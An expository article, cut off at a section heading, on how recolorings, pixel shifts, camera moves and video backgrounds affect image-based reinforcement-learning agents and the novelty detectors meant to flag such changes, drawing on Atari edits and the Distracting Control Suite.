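# Visual distractors and pixel changes as tests of novelty detection in image-based agents

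## What does it mean to change the picture but not the task?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and it sometimes receives a reward, a number that measures success. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to maximize the total reward. In much of this research the observation is an image, such as a frame of a video game or the view from a camera above a robot arm. The training images cover only part of what the agent may meet later. A car may be a different color, a screen behind the robot may start showing a video, or someone may knock the camera out of place. Researchers also build detectors to raise an alarm when an agent meets something unfamiliar. Altered images are an awkward case for these detectors because the images are new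 but the task is the same.

In the Atari game Freeway, the player moves a chicken across many lanes of traffic. In the version that *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses, the agent receives color frames of 210 by 160 pixels, has three actions (up, down, stay put) and earns one point each time the chicken reaches the top of the screen, with no other rewards. A car that hits the chicken sends it back toward the start. Suppose an agent is trained on this game and every car is then turned black. The cars still drive at the same speed in the same lanes, and a crossing still earns one point. Several research toolkits offer this edit. *HackAtari* (2024) produces it by setting the cars' color values in the game's memory to 0. In the variant in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), only the cars' color differs.

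### State and observation

The state is the true situation in the game, including the chicken's position and each car's position and speed. The observation is the picture of that situation, and it is all the agent receives. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard formal description, a partially observable Markov decision process. In it, a transition function P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, a reward function r gives the points, and an emission function Ω turns a state s into an image Ω(s). Making the cars black replaces Ω with another emission function, Ω′, and leaves P and r unchanged. Any change of this form, with rules, rewards and goal fixed, is a visual-only change.

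How much harm Ω′ can do depends on whether the state can still be read from the new picture. One way to make this exact is to require a function g that turns every new image back into the old one, so that g(Ω′(s)) = Ω(s) for every state s. For black cars, g exists because each car can be repainted in the color that belongs to its lane. An agent that applied g and then its old policy would score exactly what it scored before, so the task is no harder, and any drop in the actual agent's score comes from what its policy learned to rely on. This condition is stricter than necessary, because g only has to restore whatever the choice of action depends on. For example, *JAXtari* (2026), an easily modified version of the Atari test suite, has an edit that turns Freeway's score digits green, but a player could cross the road just as well without seeing the digits at all.

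*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) includes an edit that makes cars invisible, which fails even the weaker condition. The road looks empty where the cars are, so no function of the picture can recover their positions, and the agent gets no sign of a car until they collide. This is still a visual-only change, because P and r stay the same, but it hides information and so may lower the best score any agent could reach.

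Freezing the cars changes the dynamics P but not Ω. If the cars stop in ordinary positions, any single frame can look like one from training, and the change is visible only across a sequence of frames. Freezing the cars can also make the task easier. In the object-centric attention paper's variant, the cars stand at the edge of the screen, and crossing is trivial. The detection literature often classifies frozen cars as semantic anomalies, because the dynamics change, and black cars as sensory anomalies, because only the observations change.

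| Freeway edit | Drawing Ω | Dynamics P | Reward r | Cars readable from the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cars | new | same | same | yes |
| Invisible cars | new | same | same | no |
| Frozen cars | same | new | same | yes |
| Penalty for coming close to a car | same | same | new | yes |

The last row is another edit from *JAXtari*. It subtracts a point when the chicken gets too near a car. The images and traffic stay the same, so no detector that receives only images and actions can detect the change.

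Some edits fall between changing the picture and changing the task. In a "phantom" mode in the same 2025 collection of edits, each car switches between black and invisible about once a second. A single frame may not show the traffic, but an agent that remembers the last few seconds can work out roughly where the cars are. Whether a change hides information therefore depends partly on how much history the agent keeps.

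### What the alarm is for

Zollicoffer and colleagues define a novelty as a sudden, permanent change in the observations or transitions that occurs after training and that the agent's designers did not anticipate. A novelty detector learns what is normal in the nominal environment, the unchanged one in which the agent trained. It then gives every step an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) describe a common approach, which is to train a model to predict the next observation and use the size of its error as the score. Other detectors measure how far an observation lies from the training data, or how much several models' outputs for it differ.

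The alarm is useful only if somebody or something acts on it. Zollicoffer and colleagues imagine a robot, or an agent that handles money, that halts until an operator has worked out how to retrain it. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, give the example of a car trained in cities that meets a rural road and hands over to the driver or parks itself. An agent can also ask for help. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, treat when to ask as a decision problem, since an expert's time is costly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports an experiment with the platform game CoinRun in which an agent that asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take did better than one that never asked. But it often began to ask only after it had gone wrong, which defeats much of the purpose of asking.

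Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that false alarms cause needless shutdowns and train operators to ignore later alarms. Halting an agent because the cars have turned black looks needless if the agent still crosses the road, but sensible if it now walks into traffic. The recolored frame alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

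### Three ways to score a detector

Suppose a detector gives four ordinary Freeway frames the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three frames with black cars the scores 3.5, 5 and 6. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen changed frame scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The changed frame scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, all except 3.5 against 4, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

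The AUC does not depend on a threshold, but an alarm does. At a threshold of 3.2, the detector catches all three black-car frames but also fires on the ordinary frame that scored 4, for a false positive rate of 0.25. At 4.5, the false positive rate drops to zero, but the detector misses one black-car frame. Even a detector that wrongly fires on only 5 percent of steps does so about 25 times in a 500-step episode. Danesh and Fern measured false alarms on roughly 10 percent of nominal steps and wrote that practical use would require an improvement by orders of magnitude. Some benchmarks instead set the threshold where the detector catches 95 percent of the changed steps and report the false positive rate there. This makes detectors comparable, but an operator could not choose a threshold this way for a change nobody has seen yet.

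Detection delay is the number of steps from the moment the change becomes visible to the alarm. If the cars turn black at step 100 and the alarm comes at step 112, the delay is 12. A detector that fires at every step has a delay of zero, so the delay means little without the false positive rate. The mean delay can also mislead. Suppose a detector reacts after 4 steps in five episodes and never reacts in five others. If the evaluator records each miss as the longest possible delay, for example 334 steps, the mean is 169, which is far from the delay recorded in any episode.

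### What current benchmarks test

That 334 comes from *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026), a benchmark that compares eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The agent receives a state vector of eight numbers instead of an image: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt, the speed of rotation, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. The detectors learn from thirty normal flights, then score flights in which one of nine faults begins at step 166 of 500. Five faults corrupt the readings: noise, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden shift of all values, and readings that arrive late. The other four are a stuck engine control and three changes to the dynamics.

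Noise, dropped readings, shuffling and the sudden shift were nearly trivial to detect, with an AUC of 0.997 or more for the best detector on each. Late readings (0.697) and dynamics that change only while the main engine fires (0.636) were hard to detect. AUC alone is not enough to compare detectors, because it doesn't measure how quickly they raise an alarm. PEDM, which predicts the next state with an ensemble of neural networks, had the best average AUC (0.874), but its alarm came 272 steps after the fault on average because its threshold was set to its highest score on held-out normal flight data. A detector built on simple statistics over a sliding window had an AUC of 0.839 and took 49 steps.

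The choice of nominal steps also matters. One detector, which tracks how fast neighboring trajectories drift apart, reached 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it. It fell to 0.539, close to guessing, when they instead used the same steps of an undisturbed twin flight as the nominal ones. This is because the detector's scores rise during a flight whether or not a fault occurs.

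None of this shows how a detector responds to black cars, and it is hard to test the same kind of change on a state vector. The eight numbers are the quantities themselves, so adding noise or setting one to zero makes them wrong, whereas a black car is still where the picture shows it. The nearest equivalent is a fault from Danesh and Fern, who multiply some readings by a constant. Dividing by that constant recovers the original readings, so a function g exists, but their trained agents still lost score, dropping from 500 to 424 at balancing a pole on a cart and from 214 to 148 in LunarLander. OOD-RL-Bench doesn't allow this comparison for the five faults in the readings, because it edits the recording after the flight and the agent never acts on a corrupted value.

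Aljaafari and colleagues also use state vectors throughout, in the control tasks Cartpole, Reacher and Pusher. Their detector, DEEDEE, fits a separate outlier model (an isolation forest, built from random decision trees) to each number in the observation and averages the results. This takes little computation for a handful of numbers, but a Freeway frame has 210 × 160 × 3 = 100,800, each a color value at one pixel. Aljaafari and colleagues call for tests in high-dimensional environments.

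The transition-irreversibility paper, which builds on OOD-RL-Bench, comes a step closer to testing on images. Mittag and colleagues run fifteen detectors in six environments, five of which supply state vectors of 6 to 45 numbers. The sixth is Breakout from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, where each observation is a stack of four 10 by 10 frames with binary entries. A fixed random projection reduces these to 128 numbers before any detector receives them. The frames have no color to alter, and none of the faults redraws the scene. Detection was still harder there. The paper's own method, ACTI, had an AUC of 0.909 on Breakout and at least 0.934 in every other environment, while PEDM had 0.805 on Breakout and at least 0.885 elsewhere. With only one such environment and one projection, this is weak evidence of how full images would affect these methods.

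Some tests use real images, and a few are older than these benchmarks. Aljaafari and colleagues mention a 2021 test in which Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro added noise and motion blur to frames of the game Pong. Zollicoffer and colleagues worked from pixels in Atari, simulated robot control and small grid worlds. Their Freeway tests, which include recolored, invisible and frozen cars, are the closest match to the question here. Broad comparisons of many detectors under one protocol do not yet cover images. Mittag and colleagues list image-based environments among the things that OOD-RL-Bench still has to implement and validate.

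Research on camera-guided robots also studies visual changes, but with the aim of predicting failure. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) runs a robot policy under controlled visual shifts and has a monitor predict the period just before a failure. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses classifiers to recognize seven kinds of visual perturbation and a separate predictor to estimate the risk that the robot fails. Because the classifiers learn from labeled examples of those seven kinds, their success is little evidence that they would detect other kinds of change.

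## What do Atari game modes and edits change?

The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, had switches for choosing a game's mode and difficulty. Their effects varied by game and included faster traffic, a wider spaceship and invisible aliens. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the software that runs Atari games for learning agents, at first offered each game only in its default mode and difficulty. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version with every single-player combination of mode and difficulty. Machado and colleagues call each combination a flavor. Researchers write flavors as short codes, so m1d0 means mode 1 at difficulty 0.

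Machado and colleagues intended flavors for studying transfer, in which an agent uses what it learned in one game to play another. Two flavors of one game have more in common than two different games do. Switching flavors after training also provides a ready-made novelty, because the change is lasting and new to the agent. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) counted 414 flavors across 48 games. They liked that the console's small memory kept a game's flavors similar, and that designers had made them decades earlier to entertain people, so researchers' preferences had not shaped the test. But most flavors change how the game plays, since designers who want to entertain have little reason to change only the colors.

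In the same ALE release, Machado and colleagues added "sticky actions" to stop agents from scoring well by memorizing a sequence of button presses. Memorization could work because the console had no source of randomness, so the same presses always produced the same game. An agent that relies on a memorized sequence ignores the screen, so a visual change cannot lower its score. With sticky actions in their standard setting, the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one 25 percent of the time. A memorized sequence then soon goes wrong, and the agent has to react to the screen.

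### What a trained agent lost on other flavors

Farebrother and colleagues tested DQN (Deep Q-Network), a 2015 algorithm whose neural network estimates how much reward will follow each action. They trained it on the default flavor of four games for 50 million frames, then ran it on nine other flavors without further training. For comparison, they trained a new DQN from scratch on each of the nine flavors for the same number of frames. All scores are averages over five training runs. On the default flavors, DQN scored 31.4 in Freeway, 9,034 in Hero (a search for a trapped miner in a maze of caves), 72.5 in Breakout (a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks) and 698.8 in Space Invaders.

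| Flavor | What changes | Kind of change | DQN trained on the default | DQN trained on this flavor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | more and faster vehicles, some now buses | dynamics and drawing | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway m1d1 | as m1d0, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | dynamics and drawing | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Freeway m4d0 | vehicles switch between two speeds | dynamics | 15.8 | 29.9 |
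| Hero m1d0 | play starts at level 5 | starting point | 82.1 | 1,425 |
| Hero m2d0 | play starts at a harder level still | starting point | 33.9 | 326 |
| Breakout m12d0 | bricks are invisible and flash only when hit | hides information | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | shields slide from side to side | dynamics | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | as m1d0, with a wider ship | dynamics | 140.4 | 698.5 |
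| Space Invaders m9d0 | aliens are invisible until hit | hides information | 179.0 | 518.0 |

The wider ship changes the dynamics as well as the picture, because it makes enemy shots harder to dodge. In default Freeway, a collision knocks the chicken back one lane. At difficulty 1, it sends the chicken all the way back to the bottom, and this difference isn't visible until a car hits the chicken. The Hero flavors keep the same graphics and rules but start the agent in places it never reached in training. The default agent got to level 3 or sometimes 4, and m1d0 starts at level 5.

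Only two of the nine flavors, the invisible bricks and the invisible aliens, change only the visuals, and both hide information. None of the nine is like the black cars, which change the visuals without hiding anything.

The scores of agents trained from scratch on a changed game help show how much of a loss comes from a harder task and how much from the old policy relying on something the change removed. In Breakout, a DQN trained with invisible bricks scored 67.6, about 5 points below the 72.5 of the ordinary game, while the default agent lost 29 points when the bricks vanished. The missing information therefore seems to account for little of that loss, although the from-scratch scores varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 32.4). In Space Invaders, invisible aliens lowered the score of an agent trained with them by about 180 points and that of the default agent by about 520.

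Training from scratch is an imperfect benchmark, though. On Freeway m1d0 it reached only 4.8, while a network first trained on the default game with techniques to limit overfitting, then on m1d0 for another 50 million frames, reached 25.4. The paper also includes a baseline that ignores the screen and repeats the single best action throughout the game. It scores 5.0 on m1d0, far above the default DQN's 0.2.

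Farebrother and colleagues describe Freeway m4d0 as nearly identical to mode 1 in their list of flavors, but their discussion of the results describes it as identical to the default except that some cars speed up and slow down. The scores fit the discussion better, since an agent trained from scratch on m4d0 scored 29.9, close to the default's 31.4 and far from mode 1's 4.8. If the discussion is right, the agent trained on the default lost half its score because of a change in how cars move, which can't be seen in a single frame.

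They also saved the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames and ran each copy on the other flavors. As training went on, the agent's score on m1d0 and m1d1 rose and then fell, while its score on the default game kept improving. So how much a change lowers the score depends on the agent and on how long it has trained. Two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and a penalty on large weights, raised the score on Freeway m4d0 from 15.8 to 20.6 but lowered it on Breakout with invisible bricks from 43.4 to 31.0.

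### Editing the game's memory

The console's switches cannot turn the cars black without changing anything else, and the games' source code is not public, so *HackAtari* changes a game while it runs. The console stores the game's state in 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory. A separate project, OCAtari, had already identified which bytes hold the position, color and visibility of objects in many games.

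In Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the colors of the cars and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. The black-car edit sets the color cells to 0 and leaves the movement cells alone. Writing one number into all the movement cells makes the cars drive at the same speed, lined up in columns, without changing their colors. Some edits repeat their write at every step because the game would otherwise restore its own value. Others, such as a new starting position, need only one write when an episode begins.

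Finding the right RAM cell to edit can be tricky. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game never uses that value and replaces it at the next step.

An edit can also change more than its name suggests. In the game Asterix, one edit replaces the main character with his friend Obelix, which seems to be only a visual change. An agent that presses buttons at random can test this, because it ignores the picture and a visual-only change cannot alter its average score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the random agent scored 219 in the original Asterix and 2,063 with Obelix, so the edit must also change the rewards or the rules. But an unchanged score does not prove that the rules are unchanged. In Freeway, the random agent scored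 0 both in the original game and when an edit stopped a car at random.

The toolkit's other method recolors the finished frame. It replaces each pixel value with another from a lookup table, so it works on any ALE game without knowledge of the game's memory. A script can also swap the colors at random. Pixel replacement is slow, so the toolkit's developers advise using it only to test agents or build datasets, and using memory edits for training. It is also less precise than a memory edit, because it changes everything on the screen that shares the cars' color, while writing to the color cells changes only the cars.

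If the table sends every color to a different color, a reverse table restores the original frame, which is the function g that a harmless visual change requires. But the agent may not receive the colors at all. Machado and colleagues' DQN receives only luminance, the brightness of each pixel, and the agents in both HackAtari papers also receive images of 84 by 84 pixels, the last four frames at a time. Brightness is usually calculated as 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue, so pure red (255, 0, 0) and a medium green (0, 130, 0) both come out at 76. An edit that turns red cars into that green is obvious to a person but leaves the agent's input unchanged, so a detector that reads the color frames would raise an alarm about a change the agent cannot receive. An edit can also hide information from the agent but not from a person, because two objects that differ only in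 hue after the edit become the same gray in the agent's input.

The toolkit had 50 variations in 16 games in 2024. By 2025 it had more than 224 in more than 33 games, along with the console's own flavors. Detector studies have used both sources, including the difficulty switch in Kangaroo. For Freeway alone, the list includes five car colors, a mode that gives each car a random new color about once a second, and one that does so at every step. Other visual edits turn the river in River Raid red, swap the flag colors in Skiing and recolor the monsters in Venture. Many more edits change gameplay, such as gravity in Boxing or stationary sharks in Fishing Derby.

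### Black cars in Freeway

The first test of the black cars, in *HackAtari*, used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Agents from three training runs of 10 million frames scored 31.4 on the original game and 24.6 with black cars. Agents trained on black cars from the start scored 32.7, so the edited game is no harder to learn, and the original agents' 6.8-point drop must come from what they had learned to rely on.

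That loss of about 22 percent may understate the damage, because an agent can score well in Freeway without avoiding a single car. In Farebrother and colleagues' baselines, repeating the best single action, presumably up, scores 23.0 in the default game. Black cars would not change this score, since such an agent does not use the picture. PPO's lead over this baseline shrank from 8.4 points to 1.6 with black cars. The comparison is rough because the two papers' setups differ in some details, but it suggests that PPO lost most of its skill at dodging cars and still walked up the screen.

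Human players' average score rose from 21.7 on the original game to 29.3 with black cars, but this is weak evidence that black cars make the game easier for people. The averages come from as few as three players. Everyone got used to the original game and played it for five minutes under test before switching to the edited version, so they had more practice by then. With aligned cars the human average was 22.4, hardly above the original. Practice may have added little, or aligned cars may be harder to cross and practice made up for it. A PPO agent trained on aligned cars scored 29.1, a little below its 31.4 on the original, which slightly favors the second explanation. A fair test would have half of the players start with the edited game.

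### Color changes in the larger study

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* covers 17 games and 32 variations. Its main comparison includes six algorithms that learn from pixels: DQN, three of its relatives (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. All six trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions, then played the variations without further training. The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the episodes to limit the influence of a few very good or very bad games.

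The paper's main conclusion is that agents fail on simplified versions of games they have mastered, and most of its evidence comes from changes to gameplay. When every car in Freeway stops, human scores rise from 17.7 to 35.8, while DQN falls from 27 to 0 and IMPALA goes from 33 to 35. When the monkeys and coconuts disappear from Kangaroo, human scores rise from 460 to 2,431, but no pixel-based agent scores more than 81, down from thousands in the original. The drops are failures to adapt to new dynamics, so they provide little evidence about altered pixels. Only five of the 32 variations are plain recolorings. The table below shows them, along with two tiny shifts of the shields in Space Invaders and the removal of the background mountains in the shooting game Star Gunner. Each cell gives the score on the original game and then on the edited one.

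| Edit | Random play | Humans | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | MDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: black cars | 0 → 0 | – | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 34 → 25 |
| Boxing: player's boxer red | 1.5 → 1.1 | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 95 → −2 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 1.3 → 0.9 | – | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 284 → 261 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 1.3 → 1.0 | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 284 → 15 |
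| River Raid: new colors | 1,534 → 1,476 | – | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 15,340 → 234 |
| Space Invaders: shields 1 pixel right | 138 → 118 | – | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 | 6,183 → 2,863 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels right | 138 → 126 | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 6,183 → 820 |
| Star Gunner: no mountains | 675 → 656 | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 63,181 → 58,931 |

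The random agent's scores barely change in any row, as expected if the edits leave the task unchanged. PPO's result on black cars is also close to the 2024 result, after much longer training. DQN scores 10 and C51 scores 18 (down from 32), both below the 23.0 that an agent can earn in the default game by ignoring the screen and repeating one action.

Two Breakout edits show that the size of a visual change reveals little about its effect on an agent's score. Turning all the bricks red changes a wide band of the screen but leaves PPO's score no worse. Turning the paddle and ball red changes very few pixels but lowers PPO's score from 391 to 4. A detector that measured how many pixels had changed would therefore give a stronger novelty signal for the red bricks, the edit that does PPO no harm. The effect also depends on the agent, as the same red bricks lowered i-DQN's score from 259 to 103.

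In Boxing, every algorithm drops to roughly the level of random play or slightly below. The grayscale input may help to explain this. The player's boxer is normally white and the opponent black, and pure red has a brightness of 76 out of 255, which is closer to black than to white, so the agent may no longer be able to tell which boxer it controls. The paper does not test this explanation. In the recolored version of River Raid, all the pixel-based agents score between 234 and 721, far below the random agent's 1,476. An alarm that only handed control to a random agent would have improved these scores.

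Moving the shields changes the game as well as the image, because shields block shots and a one-pixel shift also moves the spots where the ship is safe. But the change is tiny, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* notes that people often do not notice it. It is even smaller in the agent's input, where the screen width shrinks from 160 pixels to 84 and a one-pixel shift becomes about half a pixel. DQN still lost about two thirds of its score with this shift. The result for MDQN is less certain, because its 95 percent confidence intervals for the original and edited games overlap. With a three-pixel shift, DQN and MDQN lost more than 85 percent of their scores, while the intervals for PPO and IMPALA overlap.

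Such a change is nearly the opposite of the red bricks, since it is hard to see but makes some agents lose most of their score. A detector that responds in proportion to the visible difference would probably not flag it. Whether it should depends on the agent, as it does for the mountains in Star Gunner. Removing them made no clear difference to DQN's or IMPALA's score but cut i-DQN's from 55,411 to 9,726.

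### How far the human comparison goes

The human part of the study is much larger than that of the 2024 study. The researchers recruited 160 people online and excluded 32 who did not finish, stopped playing or had technical problems. Each person had 10 to 15 minutes of free practice on one of 15 games, then played the original under test for 15 minutes and one edited version for 15 minutes. The edited version of Freeway had stopped cars, so the study has no human scores for black cars.

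Human scores did not fall in any row of the table that includes people. The increases are small compared with the uncertainty. In Boxing, for example, the average rose from −2.8 to −0.9, with a confidence interval for the edited game from −7 to 6. As in 2024, everyone played the original first, so practice may account for some of the gains. The players were also beginners. They averaged 8.4 points in Breakout, where the professional game testers often used as a reference scored 30.5 and PPO scored 391. Beginners can improve a lot with 15 more minutes of play, and their scores have much less room to fall than those of a policy that depends on precise timing. People also had information that the agents lacked. The sample instruction page for Freeway describes the modification in words, "All cars are stopped." It is still reasonable to conclude that these color changes do not make the games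 much harder for people. Together with the random agent's scores, this supports the view that the agents' losses come from their policies.

### Agents that do not receive color

The study also tests PPO agents that receive a simplified picture. One version, called binary masks, removes the background and shows each object as a filled shape with no color. This agent scored 33 in Freeway both before and after the cars turned black, and 96 in Boxing with either color of boxer. In Breakout, its score went from 259 to 256 when the paddle and ball turned red. A related version removes the background but keeps each object's appearance. Its Freeway score fell from 33 to 23 with black cars, so the objects' color mattered here, not the background.

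The same edit can remove most of a pixel-based agent's score and leave the score of an agent that uses binary masks unchanged, so an alarm triggered by the edit alone would be wrong for one of them. The masks build on OCAtari, which reads the objects' positions from the game's memory and so isn't affected by a new color. A robot with a camera would lack this advantage, because a system that had to find the cars in the image could fail when they turned black, and the agent would then no longer be robust to the change. Binary masks gave mixed results when the game's dynamics changed. In Pong, against an opponent that stands still after returning the ball, the agent with masks scored 12 and the pixel-based PPO agent scored −15. But in Freeway, the score of the agent with masks fell from 33 to 0 when all the cars were stopped.

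## How do control benchmarks alter color, background and camera?

Atari edits change a flat picture made of a few small objects, whereas a robot's camera image can change with the light, the scenery and the camera's position. Researchers study these changes mostly in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks that DeepMind released in 2018. The agent sets the forces on a simulated body to make a two-legged figure walk, make a cheetah run, swing up a pole that hangs from a cart, catch a ball on a string in a cup, spin an object with a finger, or move a two-jointed arm to a target. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns at most one point, so the highest possible score is 1,000.

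In the unmodified benchmark images, the camera angle and lighting stay the same and the background is a single still image. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Distracting Control Suite* that every change in such an image reflects a change in something the task depends on. An agent trained on these images has therefore never had to ignore irrelevant changes.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes distractors in terms close to the emission function Ω. An image combines the state s with a context c, a list of properties that the agent does not need for its decisions, such as the floor's color. Each value of c gives another way to draw the same states, and a distractor is whatever c adds to the image. The definition does not specify who decides what belongs in c. The survey's driving example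 puts the number of people at the roadside in c, along with the style of the buildings, although a careful driver would slow down for a crowd that might step out.

### The Distracting Control Suite

Stone and colleagues add distractors to the control suite by moving the camera, recoloring bodies and using video backgrounds, without changing the physics or the tasks. For camera and color, a number β between 0 and 1 sets the strength, from barely noticeable to severe. In the static setting a distractor keeps one value for a whole episode, and in the dynamic setting it changes smoothly from frame to frame.

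The camera's pose consists of a horizontal angle, a vertical angle, a sideways tilt (the roll) and a distance. With r₀ as the original distance, the limits are:

- largest value of each angle = πβ/2
- shortest distance = r₀(1 − 0.5β)
- longest distance = r₀(1 + 1.5β)

At β = 0.2, the largest angle is 18 degrees (πβ/2 radians), and the distance lies between 0.9 and 1.3 times the original, so a leg that was 30 pixels long measures between 23 and 33 pixels. In the dynamic setting, the camera also has a velocity, which changes slightly and randomly at each step. The roll can change by at most 0.72 degrees per step (πβ/50 radians), so the camera needs at least 25 steps to tilt from level to 18 degrees.

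Each color channel x of each body (red, green or blue, on a scale from 0 to 1) starts an episode at a random value between x − β and x + β. In the dynamic setting, it then changes at every frame by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.03β, but stays within that range. At β = 0.2, a channel that was 0.5 starts between 0.3 and 0.7 and then moves by about 0.006 per frame.

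The backgrounds come from DAVIS, a 2017 collection of short video clips for computer vision research. The suite projects a randomly chosen clip onto the sky behind the body. The static setting shows a single frame, while the dynamic setting plays the clip to its end and then in reverse, so the background never jumps. To make the background visible, the suite removes the floor for the two-jointed arm and makes it 70 percent transparent for the cart, the cup and the finger. The floor stays solid for the walker and the cheetah, which need it for their tasks.

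Background difficulty is the number of clips in use, from 0 to 60. A single clip already replaces the whole sky, so adding more doesn't alter any one frame further, but it does make the backgrounds harder to learn to ignore.

### Agents trained on plain images

Stone and colleagues trained six kinds of agent for 500,000 steps on the plain suite and then tested them with one distractor at a time. They ran two learning algorithms, SAC (soft actor-critic) and QT-Opt, each on unmodified images, with random cropping (RAD), and with averages over two random crops (DrQ). Without distractors, the four kinds of agent that used cropping averaged between 801 and 836 points over six tasks, and the other two averaged 265 and 372.

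The best agents lost half their score at a camera scale of 0.2 and at a color scale of 0.6. For the background, the researchers faded the video in gradually, and the best agents lost half their score before the video's weight reached 0.1. At that weight, the sky is 10 percent video and 90 percent original, so no sky pixel can change by more than 25.5 of the 255 levels. By comparison, a color scale of 0.6 can change a body's color channel by 153 levels.

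A faint video over a wide area therefore did as much damage as a strong recoloring of a small body. In Breakout, by contrast, the small red paddle and ball harmed PPO far more than the wide band of red bricks. The suite also makes some floors transparent to show the video, and this visible change may have contributed to the background result.

### Training with the distractors switched on

When an agent trains with distractors, they become part of its nominal environment and are no longer novel. This training improved scores most under background changes and also helped under camera changes, but it made little difference for color. As the number of training videos grew, agents did worse on those videos and better on 30 unseen ones, until the gain leveled off. Agents trained with moving distractors did better than those trained with still ones, perhaps because moving distractors change every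 frame instead of every episode.

Stone and colleagues then combined all three distractors into benchmarks where agents both train and test with the distractors. The easy level uses 4 videos and a scale of 0.1 for camera and color, and the medium level uses 8 videos and a scale of 0.2. The paper also adds a "blind" test, which uses the medium settings but turns the camera backwards so the picture shows nothing relevant to the task. It defines no hard level. The table gives average scores over the six tasks for the two algorithms with random cropping.

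| Distractors in training and testing | SAC with cropping | QT-Opt with cropping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 836 | 820 |
| Easy, static | 182 | 317 |
| Easy, dynamic | 270 | 343 |
| Medium, static | 113 | 165 |
| Medium, dynamic | 89 | 103 |

At the medium dynamic level, agents scored barely more than in the blind test. Blind scores are above zero because some tasks award points even when the agent does nothing useful, just as a Freeway agent that ignores the cars still earns points for walking up the screen. A score of 103 out of 820 therefore overstates how much skill the agents retained.

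The distractors also lowered scores more together than their separate effects would suggest. At the easy dynamic level, QT-Opt kept 80 percent of its score with the moving camera alone, 97 percent with color alone and 87 percent with backgrounds alone. If the effects were independent, it would keep about 68 percent (0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87) with all three, but it kept 42 percent. Testing one change at a time can thus make an agent look safer than it is, and a detector with a separate threshold for each kind of change could miss several small changes that have a large combined effect.

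### When a camera move hides information

The blind test is the clearest case of a change that hides information. Whether a smaller camera move also hides information depends on the geometry. The walker swings its legs in a plane that the original camera faces from the side, so turning the camera by an angle φ around the body multiplies horizontal distances in that plane by about cos φ. At 18 degrees the factor is 0.95, and the legs are about as easy to see as before. At 90 degrees, the limit at β = 1, the factor is 0, and a leg stretched forward looks almost like a leg stretched back. Raising the camera by 90 degrees puts it directly above the walker and hides the walker's height, which matters because the walker is rewarded for standing tall.

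Moving the camera closer can also hide part of the scene. In the cart and pole task, the camera points at the cart's starting position and does not follow it. At 0.9 times the original distance, the picture covers about 90 percent of its former width, so a cart near the end of its track may leave the frame. The agent then has to rely on memory until the cart returns.

Tilting the camera hides little, but it can make a walker's posture ambiguous. An upright walker filmed by a camera tilted 18 degrees looks much like a leaning walker filmed by a level one. The floor line distinguishes the two cases if the floor is visible. Two changes that each look harmless can therefore hide information when combined, as when the camera is tilted and a video covers the floor.

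Recoloring can also hide information, because at a color scale of 1 a body can take any color, including by chance the color of whatever is behind it.

### Changing one visual factor at a time

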